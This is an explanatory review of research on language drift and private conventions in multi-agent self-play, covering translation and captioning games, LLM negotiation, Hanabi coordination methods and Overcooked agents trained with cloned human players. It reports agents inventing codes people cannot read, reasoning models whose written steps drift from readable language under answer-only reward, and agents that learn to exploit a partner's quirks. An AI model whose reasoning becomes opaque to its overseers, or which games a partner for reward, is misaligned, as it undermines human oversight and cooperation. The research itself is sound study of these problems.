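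Mixing in human translations is simpler than seeded iterated learning and did almost as well, but it requires balancing the English score against the German score. When Lu and colleagues gave the human data five times as much weight, the English score rose to 30.8 and the German score fell to 24.6. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), by the same team, reported further weaknesses in both methods. After about 150,000 steps, the English of agents trained with mixed-in data suddenly collapsed. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its speakers assigned lower probability to human translations. A combined method, which uses human data while training the teacher, prevented the collapse and partly corrected the other problem.

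These methods don't remove the pressure to drift. When Lu and colleagues switched from seeded iterated learning to ordinary joint training partway through, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising. Their evidence from human raters is also limited. Twenty-two people compared pairs of English translations. Raters who could see the French preferred seeded iterated learning to unrestricted joint training in 88% of comparisons. Their preferences among seeded iterated learning, mixed-in data and the original pretrained model were not statistically significant.

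### Choosing among a model's own sentences

Lazaridou and colleagues tested their remedy with people in the listener's role. They trained a captioning model on human captions and froze it. For each scene, this model proposes 20 captions, and a separate scoring network, trained on the task reward, picks one. Reward can therefore change which sentence the speaker sends, but not how the captioning model writes. In the "noisy channel" version, the scoring network estimates how likely a listener would be to pick the target after reading each caption, and combines this with the caption's probability under the captioning model. The "product of experts" version directly scores how well a caption suits the pair of scenes.

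The table gives success rates on difficult pairs of scenes, with 400 human answers for each speaker.

| Speaker | With the listener it trained with | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no human text | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model fine-tuned on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captioning and reward trained together | 94% | 71% |
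| Reranking, product of experts | 92% | 81% |
| Reranking, noisy channel | 83% | 86% |

A speaker's success with its training partner is weak evidence that it will succeed with people. People guessed at chance level with the speaker that scored 98% with its own listener. Fine-tuning the captioning model on reward made it work less well with people, even with a KL penalty. This penalty discourages a policy from moving its action probabilities far from those of a reference policy. Only the reranking speakers did better with people than the plain captioning model, and only the noisy-channel speaker's improvement was statistically significant.

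Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a frozen listener, trained beforehand on well-chosen human captions. Human success rose from 69% to 75% for fine-tuning with the KL penalty and from 81% to 86% for product of experts, barely changed for the noisy-channel speaker, and fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker that learned captioning and reward together. Training with this listener transferred better to people than training with the frozen partner in the negotiation study, perhaps because the listener only had to interpret a caption and had no bargaining habits to exploit.

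Reranking works only if the model produces a good sentence to choose. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that a general-purpose language model, which is less closely tied to the picture, might not produce one.

### Self-play with a pretrained language model

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to the negotiation game with GPT-3.5 and trained both players. They rewarded each player with its own points plus λ times the other player's points. The game is the original, semi-competitive one when λ is 0, fully cooperative when λ is 1, and zero-sum when λ is −1.

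In each round of training, two copies of the model play 500 games, and each game yields a transcript from each player's side. The procedure fine-tunes the model to imitate the transcripts with above-average scores, then repeats with the new model, for up to ten rounds. The main experiments used no human negotiations and no penalty for departing from English. Crowd workers then played 1,175 games with models from different rounds.

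| Game | Partner | Score before | Best score | Deals before | Deals after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | Copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Semi-competitive | People | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative | Copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative | People | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The highest possible score in a single game is 10 in the semi-competitive version and 19 in the cooperative one. Most of the improvement came from finishing more games. The untrained model broke the format rules, invented items and contradicted itself. According to GPT-4's labels, the share of inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6% in the semi-competitive game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. Among semi-competitive games that ended in a deal, scores rose over the rounds in self-play (a correlation of 0.34) but not with people (−0.04),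 so the model's gains beyond reaching a deal did not carry over to people.

Dialogues in the semi-competitive game became shorter and used fewer distinct words, while those in the cooperative game became much longer and their vocabulary held steady or grew. Liao and colleagues suggest that cooperating players benefit from sharing everything they know, often including the exact value of each item. They also suggest that long arguments between competing players tend to end without a deal, so the filter discards them. Human partners sometimes entered the wrong deal because they had not read the long cooperative messages to the end.

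In the zero-sum version, the model developed a private convention. The rules ask each player to enter the items it will receive, but the model learned to enter the items the other player should receive. Suppose the players agree that one takes three books and the other takes two hats and a ball. Two copies of the model can still complete this deal, because their swapped entries add up to the full set. But if only one player swaps, both enter the same items and the deal fails. In preliminary tests, about 95% of games with people ended without agreement, and the model did not improve against GPT-4 either. Liao and colleagues blame the small number of successful games, which let a few odd successes dominate the fine-tuning data. Failing to agree in a zero-sum game gives both players 0, which is also the average score between equals, so the habit lowers the model's score little there, but it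 would severely reduce both players' scores in a cooperative game.

### Why earlier agents drifted more

Liao and colleagues offer several explanations for the mild drift in the other two versions. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to itself. A stronger language model may generalise better from self-play. Because pretraining text comes from many people, a language model may also act somewhat differently from one conversation to the next, which would make self-play similar to training with a population of partners.

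Some of their results support the first explanation. Scores with people in the cooperative game had begun to fall before the tenth round. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on semi-competitive games played by GPT-4, so it had learned the rules before self-play began. Its score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds and dropped to 3.6 in the third, while its self-play score fell only from 5.8 to 5.6. We would expect this pattern if self-play first corrects basic errors and then adapts the model to itself, though a single drop could be noise.

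GPT-3.5 and the older agents also had different starting points. After ten rounds, GPT-3.5 reached deals with people in 76.5% of semi-competitive games, the same rate as the 2017 imitation model before any reinforcement learning. Much of what GPT-3.5 gained from self-play was basic skill that the older agents had already learned from human data, and which helps with any partner.

The training method probably mattered too. Liao and colleagues' procedure selects some of the model's own conversations and trains the model to imitate them, much as reranking selects among captions and seeded iterated learning imitates a teacher. Earlier training instead adjusted agents' word choices directly to raise the reward, often over tens of thousands of steps. Because the model, the method and the length of training changed together, we cannot tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

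### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Language models are now commonly trained together, but there is still little direct evidence about drift between them. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares several self-play methods for language models in negotiation and in a game where each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. Most of these methods use online reinforcement learning, which is closer to the methods that caused drift in earlier agents than to Liao and colleagues' filtering. One of them, SPIRAL, includes a correction meant to prevent "thinking collapse", in which a model stops writing out its reasoning.

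In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained 30-billion-parameter model earned more than twice the reward of much larger models and kept its advantage against stronger counterparties it had not met in training. This is evidence that it did not just learn to exploit its training partner, but, as with the 2017 agents, people may walk away from a bargainer that other programs tolerate.

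The clearest recent results on drift concern single models. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and often train with a reward for the final answer only. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[ D( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ], averaged over prompts x,

where P is the distribution of human language and D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that training on answer reward allows this quantity to grow without limit, because the reward does not depend on the wording of the steps. Supervised training on a fixed body of text keeps it below a finite bound. In their experiments, separate runs from the same model and data developed different ways of writing, as self-play runs do when they settle on different conventions.

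They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. The proof does not quantify this reduction, and real training usually stops well short of that maximum. In the translation game, restraining drift improved the task score. But Sullivan and Koller point to a case in which a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, easier to read but lowered the model's performance.

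Pretrained models can also develop opaque codes without joint training. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompted models that process text and images to play a game of identifying pictures. The resulting codes were often easier for the models to understand than for people.

Agents that invent their own code produce one that only their own partner can read. Those in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) succeeded 98.0% of the time in self-play and 14.4% in cross-play. The researchers tried relabelling the messages, but this did not make the codes compatible. Teaching agents a human-defined language during joint training works better. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers sent messages such as "north" to a team trained to hunt prey, and the agents became more likely to move in that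 direction. The effect was less clear for "west" because these agents already tended to move left without a message.

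## Hanabi: changing self-play so that strangers can coordinate

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can communicate only through a small number of hints. Agents that learn it by self-play reach nearly perfect scores, partly by giving the hints private meanings, much as the agents in the translation game did with "punk". Researchers have since found several ways to train agents by self-play that can still cooperate with partners they have never met.

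### The rules

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed Hanabi as a benchmark for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*. Two to five players try to build one pile of cards in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each colour. Players can see everyone's cards except their own.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding a card or completing a pile. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit. The team scores a point for each card in the piles, up to 25. Under the official rules, a team that loses all its lives scores 0, but many researchers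 still count the cards in its piles.

Hints alone cannot identify every card. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, with eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed piles. The team has to play 25 cards, and fully identifying one takes both a colour and a number, though one hint can cover several cards. Players therefore also consider why a teammate chose a particular hint. Even beginners will play a card they know only partly, reasoning that their teammate probably would not have pointed it out unless it was playable.

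Experienced players take this reasoning further with a move called the finesse. Suppose the white pile needs a 2 and the red pile is empty. Player A tells player C that one of C's cards is a 2, and that card is red. C will probably assume it is the white 2 and try to play it, which would lose the team a life. But B moves before C and can see the red 2. B concludes that the hint makes sense only if B holds the red 1, and plays their newest card. If B is right, C can then play the red 2, so the team plays two cards after a single hint.

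### Private meanings

Self-play agents also learn to get more from a hint than its literal content, but people could not work out the extra meaning. The "red" or "yellow" code mentioned earlier comes from *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), whose agent averaged 24.17 points over 100,000 two-player games. Its partner played the newest card over 80% of the time after either hint, and discarded it over 25% of the time after "white" or "blue". About 40% of what the players learned about their hands came from conventions like these, and the rest from the literal hints and counting cards.

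The code is useful because players usually know least about their newest card. But the rules don't favour red over green for this purpose, so another training run can produce a different code. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to mark the fourth card as safe to discard, while another used different colours to show which card to play. They also paired ten agents from separate runs. Each agent scored at least 20 with itself, but scores dropped sharply when the agents were paired with each other, and some scored close to 0 with every other partner.

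Hu and colleagues measured the same collapse while developing Other-Play. They trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, which was then the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. The agents covered four network designs, with three seeds for each. They averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card".

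Bard and colleagues also trained agents with Rainbow, a method that learns to estimate the value of each action. Separate Rainbow runs, however, arrived at nearly the same strategy. The researchers suspect this happened because the agents remembered only the last action, which left few strategies available, and because they began with a lot of random exploration. Almost every game failed during that exploration, so all runs may have started learning from similar estimates. Rainbow's two-player score was lower, at 20.64.

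### Other-Play: relabelling the game

Other-Play removes the advantage of conventions such as "red means play" during training. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways to relabel states, observations and actions without changing the rules or rewards. Swapping red and green everywhere in Hanabi gives the same game, but swapping 1s and 5s does not, because players must start each pile with a 1 and the deck has more 1s than 5s.

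Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest return J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

J_OP(π) = E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ], with the symmetry φ drawn at random,

where φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after relabelling. In the three-action game, the only symmetry besides leaving everything alone is to swap actions 1 and 2. A pair that always plays action 1 earns 2 when φ changes nothing and −2 when φ swaps the actions, so its Other-Play score is 0. A pair that always plays action 3 earns 1 either way. Other-Play therefore selects action 3, while self-play selects action 1 or 2.

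To apply this to Hanabi, Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own random relabelling of the five colours at the start of every training game. Suppose an agent hints "red" to mean that its partner's newest card is playable, and the partner reads either of two colours as that signal. After relabelling, red becomes one of those two colours in only two games out of five on average, so the agents gain little from the code. They can still give special meanings to numbers, which are not relabelled, and in practice they do.

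The researchers also tested an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or neither.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores by almost 13 points while hardly lowering self-play scores. Card prediction alone raised cross-play scores by 15 points, which Hu and colleagues attribute to agents acting more on literal information and confident predictions. Card prediction can therefore discourage private codes, as Other-Play's relabelling does, though the two methods worked best together.

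### Symmetries and ties

Other-Play works only with symmetries that the designer supplies. Colours in Hanabi are an easy case, but a designer may not know all the symmetries of a more complicated task. According to Forkel and colleagues, a later algorithm can learn symmetries from experience, but only approximately, and it may miss some.

Even with a full list of the game's symmetries, Other-Play does not remove every arbitrary convention. One agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours leaves this rule unchanged, so Other-Play does not penalise it. Another run could just as well use every colour hint to mean "play your fourth card".

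Treutlein and colleagues showed that this is a flaw in the objective itself. Hu and colleagues had argued that Other-Play is the best possible method when players cannot share labels, but their proof assumed that only one policy achieves the highest Other-Play score. That assumption fails in a small game where two players each pull one of two identical levers, see what the other did, and pull again, earning a point whenever they match. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule guarantees a second match, and neither depends on what the levers are called. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always miss in the second round.

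Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this flaw, rather than poor training, may explain why agents that Hu and colleagues trained with Other-Play alone still scored over eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play. But some evidence points to training details, since agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly and scores fell as the networks became more complicated. Both explanations could be right if several policies are equally good and simple networks usually find the same one.

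Treutlein and colleagues fixed the method by adding a tie-breaking rule that every designer uses to choose among the best policies. They proved that the resulting method is optimal for players without shared labels. But the rule is an arbitrary convention that the designers have to agree on in advance. They concluded that the formal problem did not capture the goal of zero-shot coordination well.

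### Off-belief learning: ignoring the reasons behind past actions

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses private codes without using symmetries. A code works only if the receiver draws conclusions from a teammate's choice of action. If a player says "green", the rules guarantee that the card is green, but the conclusion that it is also playable depends on how the teammate chooses hints. Off-belief learning removes conclusions that depend on the teammate's choices from training, then restores them in a controlled way.

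The method starts from a fixed base policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. A neural network learns to predict the agent's hidden cards from what the agent has seen, assuming both players have followed π₀ so far. Since a random player gives hints for no reason, the network learns to use only their literal content. When the agent then trains, the method repeatedly draws a possible hand from these predictions, simulates the agent's next action and the partner's reply with that hand, and updates the agent's estimates from the outcome.

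The resulting policy, π₁, acts as if all past actions came from π₀ and all future ones will come from π₁. The value it assigns to a situation is

V(τᵢ) = E[ V^π₁(τ) ], with τ drawn from B_π₀(τᵢ).

Here τᵢ is what player i has seen and done, τ is a full history including the hidden cards, and B_π₀(τᵢ) is the distribution over full histories given τᵢ, assuming everyone played π₀.

The difference between past and future matters in a small game that Hu and colleagues used as a test. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or off with no penalty, let Bob see the animal for a penalty of 5, or quit for a reward of 1. Bob can guess, which earns the pair 10 if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or quit for a reward of 0.5.

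- In self-play, Alice uses the light. Some runs learn that "on" means dog and others that it means cat, so pairs from different runs earn 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise.
- An agent trained as a best response to a random partner quits. Showing the animal costs 5, and a random Bob earns only about 0.17 on average afterwards.
- With off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, because a random Alice would set it without regard to the animal. Bob would therefore quit, and the pair would get 0.5. But Alice expects Bob to guess correctly after seeing the animal, so showing it is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Every run chooses this.

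Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀, the method can produce only one result. The policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated return and T is a positive constant that controls randomness. At the last move of a game, Q depends only on the rules and the fixed beliefs, so these determine the action probabilities. Those probabilities then determine Q at the move before, and so on back to the start. Self-play does not guarantee a single result because the right interpretation of a past action depends on the policy that the agents are still learning.

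The proof requires players to take turns. In a one-step game with simultaneous moves, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. A designer can avoid this by putting the moves in order and hiding the first from the second player. In the three-action game, the second player then assumes that the first chose at random, which gives actions 1 and 2 an expected return of ⅓ each and action 3 a return of 1. The second player picks action 3, and the pair earns 1. All designers must use the same order because a different order can change the result.

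### Restoring conventions level by level

Agents trained with the first level of off-belief learning scored 20.92 points in Hanabi with almost no conventions. In over 60% of cases, the agent knew both the colour and the number of the card it played. In another 28% it knew only the number, but in the cases Hu and colleagues inspected, the card was safe to play whatever its colour.

The second level of training uses the first-level policy as its new base. The agent now assumes that teammates share useful facts and avoid harmful moves. For example, if a teammate passes up an action that looks good, the agent infers that the teammate can see a reason against it. Each later level uses the policy from the previous level as its base.

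| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play, same network | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

By level 4, the agents scored almost as high as Other-Play in self-play and two points higher in cross-play. Each of their conventions follows from what a sensible player at the level below would do, so separate runs arrive at nearly the same ones. The cross-play advantage was larger with three players, where level 4 scored 23.02 and Other-Play scored 17.36.

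The uniqueness proof assumes exact calculation, but training produces noisy estimates for situations that rarely occur, and each level amplifies the noise from the level before. In the cat and dog game, this caused separate runs to begin diverging at higher levels. The method is also slow. In Forkel and colleagues' later version, one two-player run up to level 6 took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor.

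### High entropy regularisation

Forkel and colleagues found that a common setting in ordinary self-play can do much of the same work. Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), over all actions a.

Entropy is highest when every action is equally likely and 0 when the policy always picks the same one. Developers usually add a small bonus to keep an agent exploring. A coefficient α sets its size, and the policy moves in the direction

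∇J(π) + α E[ Σ ∇H(π(· | τₜ)) ], summed over the steps t of a game.

Forkel and colleagues prove that in every finite cooperative game, training with α above some threshold leads to the same policy from any starting point. This policy treats symmetric actions alike, so policies from different runs score as well together as they do in self-play. Unlike Other-Play, the method doesn't require a list of symmetries.

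The theorem holds because a large enough α makes entropy dominate the update. Entropy has a single peak, at the uniformly random policy, so every run ends near that point. The rewards shift the policy slightly towards better actions, in the same way in every run. At the end of training, each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is its expected return if everyone continues with the same noisy policy. Acting this randomly would make the agent play badly, so after training the researchers make it always take its most probable action.

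In the three-action game, actions 1 and 2 are worth about ⅓ each with a nearly random partner and action 3 is worth about 1, so the final policy plays action 3. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments with this game, separate runs became compatible somewhere between α = 1.0 and α = 1.2. At lower values, some runs still settled on action 1 and others on action 2.

The theorem covers policies stored as a table and updated by following the exact gradient continuously. An earlier version of the paper also covered the noisy, finite steps of real training, but the researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof, so that claim is now a conjecture. The form of the bonus also matters, because a popular variant also rewards an agent for reaching situations where it can act randomly later. For example, if matching on action 1 or action 2 leads to an extra round with ten pointless choices, this variant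 gives players more reason to match on one of those actions as α rises.

The researchers trained their Hanabi agents with independent PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which each agent learns from its own observations.

| Players | α | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
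| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

In the two-player game, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average cross-play score by nine points and lowered the self-play score by 0.03. The new cross-play score beat the previous best of 24.30, set by a variant of off-belief learning. A run took about 40 hours, a sixth of the time needed for six levels of off-belief learning. These averages come from only four or five runs per setting, but the differences are far larger than the reported errors.

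### Games where high entropy gives poor play

Because the agent learns what its actions are worth with a partner who often acts at random, it will avoid a good plan that depends on a reliable partner. Forkel and colleagues show this in a version of the cat and dog game in which either player can quit for 1. If showing the animal costs 3, agents trained with a high coefficient learn to show it and earn 7. If it costs 8, showing it would still earn 10 − 8 = 2, more than quitting. But when α is high enough to make the runs compatible, Alice cannot count on Bob to guess correctly, so she quits for 1. Off-belief learning would find the better plan because it has Alice assume that Bob will act sensibly from then on.

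A second example is a one-step game in which both players earn 3 if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, earn 2 if they both choose action 3, and earn nothing otherwise. With a random partner, actions 1 and 2 each return 1 on average and action 3 returns ⅔. High entropy training therefore favours actions 1 and 2 equally, and players who cannot tell them apart match half the time, earning 1.5 on average when they could earn 2 by both choosing action 3. Other-Play chooses action 3, because relabelling lowers the score of action 1 to 1.5. Off-belief learning favours actions 1 and 2, as high entropy training does, even when the players move in order, because the second player treats the first player's move as random.

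The problem also appeared in Yokai, the cooperative benchmark that Wolski and colleagues used. There, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when α was so high that the agents could hardly learn the game. A developer can check for this problem by measuring both scores at several values of α, as Forkel and colleagues recommend.

### A generalist agent trained by plain self-play

Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, produced compatible agents by changing how the game is presented. Hanabi agents usually receive a long string of bits and choose from a fixed, numbered list of actions. R3D2 instead reads a written description of the tokens, piles, visible hands and hints. A small pretrained language model turns this description and each possible action, such as "reveal blue 2", into vectors, which the agent combines to estimate the action's value. Because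 the format does not depend on the number of players, one agent can learn games with two to five players.

R3D2 trains by self-play alone, without Other-Play or off-belief learning. In two-player games, its cross-play score was about the same as its self-play score. It also cooperated fairly well with agents trained by other methods, especially off-belief learning. With three to five players, its cross-play scores fell but stayed above 15. In those games, agents trained by ordinary self-play or Other-Play did poorly with partners from other runs.

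Sudhakar and colleagues credit the text format. Two situations that differ only by a swap of colours have almost identical descriptions, so the agent tends to treat them alike. To separate the effect of reading text from that of describing actions in words, they trained an agent that read text but chose from the usual fixed list of actions. It did better in cross-play than an ordinary agent but worse than R3D2, so both changes helped.

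Another possible explanation is that all runs began with the same pretrained language model, which could have led them to the same conventions. This would be a case of the shared parameters that Treutlein and colleagues want to rule out. Sudhakar and colleagues found that agents learned faster from pretrained weights than from random ones, but we can't infer from this whether agents with different starting weights would have been compatible. They also used only three seeds per method.

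R3D2 and the entropy results show that self-play does not have to produce conventions that only agents trained together understand. How much the conventions differ between separate runs also depends on the network, the format of the game and the amount of randomness in training.

### Cross-play between seeds as a test

Nearly all these scores come from agents that share their code and differ mainly in their seeds. In the Yokai test described earlier, Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play agents did about as well with partners from other implementations as with partners from their own. They trained 176 policies, eight for each implementation, and varied details such as the network type, the starting weights, the learning rate schedule and the number of layers.

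The result may not carry over to Hanabi or to other methods. One team wrote all 22 versions, so they probably differ less than programs from separate companies would. The 11 that learned the game well enough to be compared all used recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier turns. In Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, networks without this memory needed a much higher entropy coefficient for separate runs to be compatible.

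A good score with partners trained from other seeds is also a poor guide to how an agent will do with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their seeds, but it averaged 9.15 with people and lost all its lives in 85% of games. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 and lost all its lives in 45%. It did better than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The players knew the game but were not experts, and they had no information about how either agent worked.

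More experienced players rely heavily on conventions. One online community publishes and teaches its own system, and Fukushima and Puphal (2026) found in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that its players depend on conventions more than off-belief agents do at any level. An agent that has learned to avoid arbitrary meanings will miss much of what such a teammate is trying to tell it. People can also form conventions during a game as they get used to one another, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that off-belief learning does not capture this.

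## Overcooked: training with cloned human players

None of the Hanabi agents described so far learned from recorded human games. Training an agent with a clone of human players is a more direct way to prepare it to cooperate with people. Carroll and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a cooking game that researchers still use to study such cooperation.

### The game and its five kitchens

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together. In the simplified research version, two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, fill a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, each player moves in one of four directions, does nothing, or interacts with whatever is in front of them, for example to pick up an onion or put it on a counter. The players need to divide the work and keep out of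 each other's way. Both see the whole kitchen, so they don't need hints as in Hanabi.

Carroll and colleagues designed most of their five kitchens, or layouts, to make this difficult.

| Layout | Main difficulty | Human games used |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players share a small space and easily collide | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One player is better placed to fill pots, the other to deliver soup | 17 |
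| Coordination Ring | The players must agree on a direction around a ring | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the central counter is quicker than carrying them round | 15 |

### Two clones from one set of games

The researchers recruited pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They discarded unfinished games and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one player could score alone. For each kitchen, they randomly split the remaining games into two groups and trained one clone on each group. One clone served as the human model for training agents, and the other as the human proxy for testing them.

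Each clone was a small neural network that predicted a player's next action from 64 features, such as the relative positions of the nearest onion and the other player. The researchers chose these features by hand to help the clones generalise from so few games. They trained five versions of each clone and picked one by hand, making sure that the proxy scored slightly higher than the human model, because they expected that a clone would normally play a little worse than the people it imitated.

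When paired with themselves, most clones did about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. They also got stuck, for example by walking into each other over and over. A person would soon try something else, but these networks had no memory, so they kept responding to the same situation in the same way. The researchers added a rule that made a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position.

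### From self-play to the clone

The agent trained by reinforcement learning with a cloned human player built into the game. In most kitchens, training with the clone from the start worked badly. The clone could earn points by itself, so the agent relied on it and never learned to cook well.

The researchers therefore started with self-play, which taught the agent the basic skills, and then steadily raised the share of training with the clone to 100%. In Cramped Room, the increase began after 500,000 time steps and ended after 3 million. This schedule wasn't necessary in Forced Coordination, because the clone could not earn any reward there without the agent's help.

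They compared this agent with three others. The first trained by self-play. The second came from population-based training, which trained three agents with one another and regularly replaced the worst with a copy of the best that used slightly different training settings. The third was the human model, used as an agent to test pure imitation. The "gold standard" agent, trained with the proxy itself, was the benchmark.

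### Results with the human proxy

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with their own partners, but with the proxy they struggled even to match pure imitation. The agent trained with the clone outscored them both and came closer to the gold standard. It still fell short because the two clones differed. The gold standard was lower than the self-play scores because the proxy played worse than a self-play partner.

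The self-play agents failed partly because they had learned narrow routines. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot. If the partner was filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for someone to collect the soup from the top. In Coordination Ring, they usually relied on everyone moving in the same direction at each stage of the task, and kept colliding with partners who didn't. The agent trained with the clone used both pots in Asymmetric Advantages. In Coordination Ring, it tended to adapt to its partner's route when carrying onions, but took the shorter route regardless of its partner when carrying a plate to a finished soup.

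### Results with people

Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the self-play and population-trained agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage across all kitchens was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population-based training).

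These figures exclude 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early, and in many others the person mostly tested the agent, for instance by getting in its way. With these games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The agent did particularly well in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, where it also beat pairs of people. Carroll and colleagues infer that it would have beaten pure imitation in these cases too, since a clone rarely outperforms the people it copies, but they did not test imitation with people. The agent had less of an advantage in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor.

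The benefit was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, self-play agents always carried a soup out by the same path, even when someone was standing in it. People learned to step aside, which the proxy could not do. This mainly helped the self-play agents, because their habits took more getting used to. The human model also probably resembled the proxy more than it resembled a new person, since both clones learned from the same pool of games.

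The clone may instead have helped because it acts more randomly than a self-play partner, which exposes the agent to more varied situations, whether or not they are typical of people. The researchers thought this unlikely, because population-based training should also add variety and yet produced agents with similar problems. But their population had only three members, so this is weak evidence.

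### How a clone's errors reach the agent

The harm a wrong partner model can do is clearest in an agent that did no learning. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that searched for its best actions given a prediction of its partner's action in each state. To keep the search manageable, they tested it in only two kitchens and made the clones always take their most probable action.

The planner did well with the proxy when it used the proxy's own policy to model its partner. When it used the other clone's policy instead, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. For example, suppose the planner waits for its partner to leave a doorway, as its model predicts, while the real partner waits for the planner to move. Nothing changes, so both keep waiting. A random action could break such a loop, so this test is harsher than one with partners that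 sometimes vary their actions. Still, the two clones were trained by the same method on games from the same pool, and the differences between them were enough to cause the failure.

Even a low error rate does not guarantee a small loss. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, prove a result from which we can work out a limit. Suppose that in every state, the model and the person choose different actions with a probability of at most δ. With that person, the best response to the model then falls short of the best possible agent by at most

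4δR / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward in a single step and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. Carroll and colleagues' agents trained with γ = 0.99, and a soup is worth 20. With an error rate of 1%, the limit is 8,000. That tells us nothing, because even a team that served a soup at every step would earn a discounted total of only 2,000. To guarantee a loss of less than one soup, δ would have to be below 1 in 40,000.

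The actual loss may be much smaller than this worst case. But the condition covers every state, including those missing from the recorded games, and reinforcement learning may train the agent to steer the game towards such states if the clone's errors there increase the reward.

The rule for freeing stuck clones could lead an agent to learn a partner exploit. If the agent blocks a clone's way for three steps, the clone starts moving at random and may eventually move aside. The agent could therefore learn to stay put until its partner moves, but a person might stay put too, or get annoyed.

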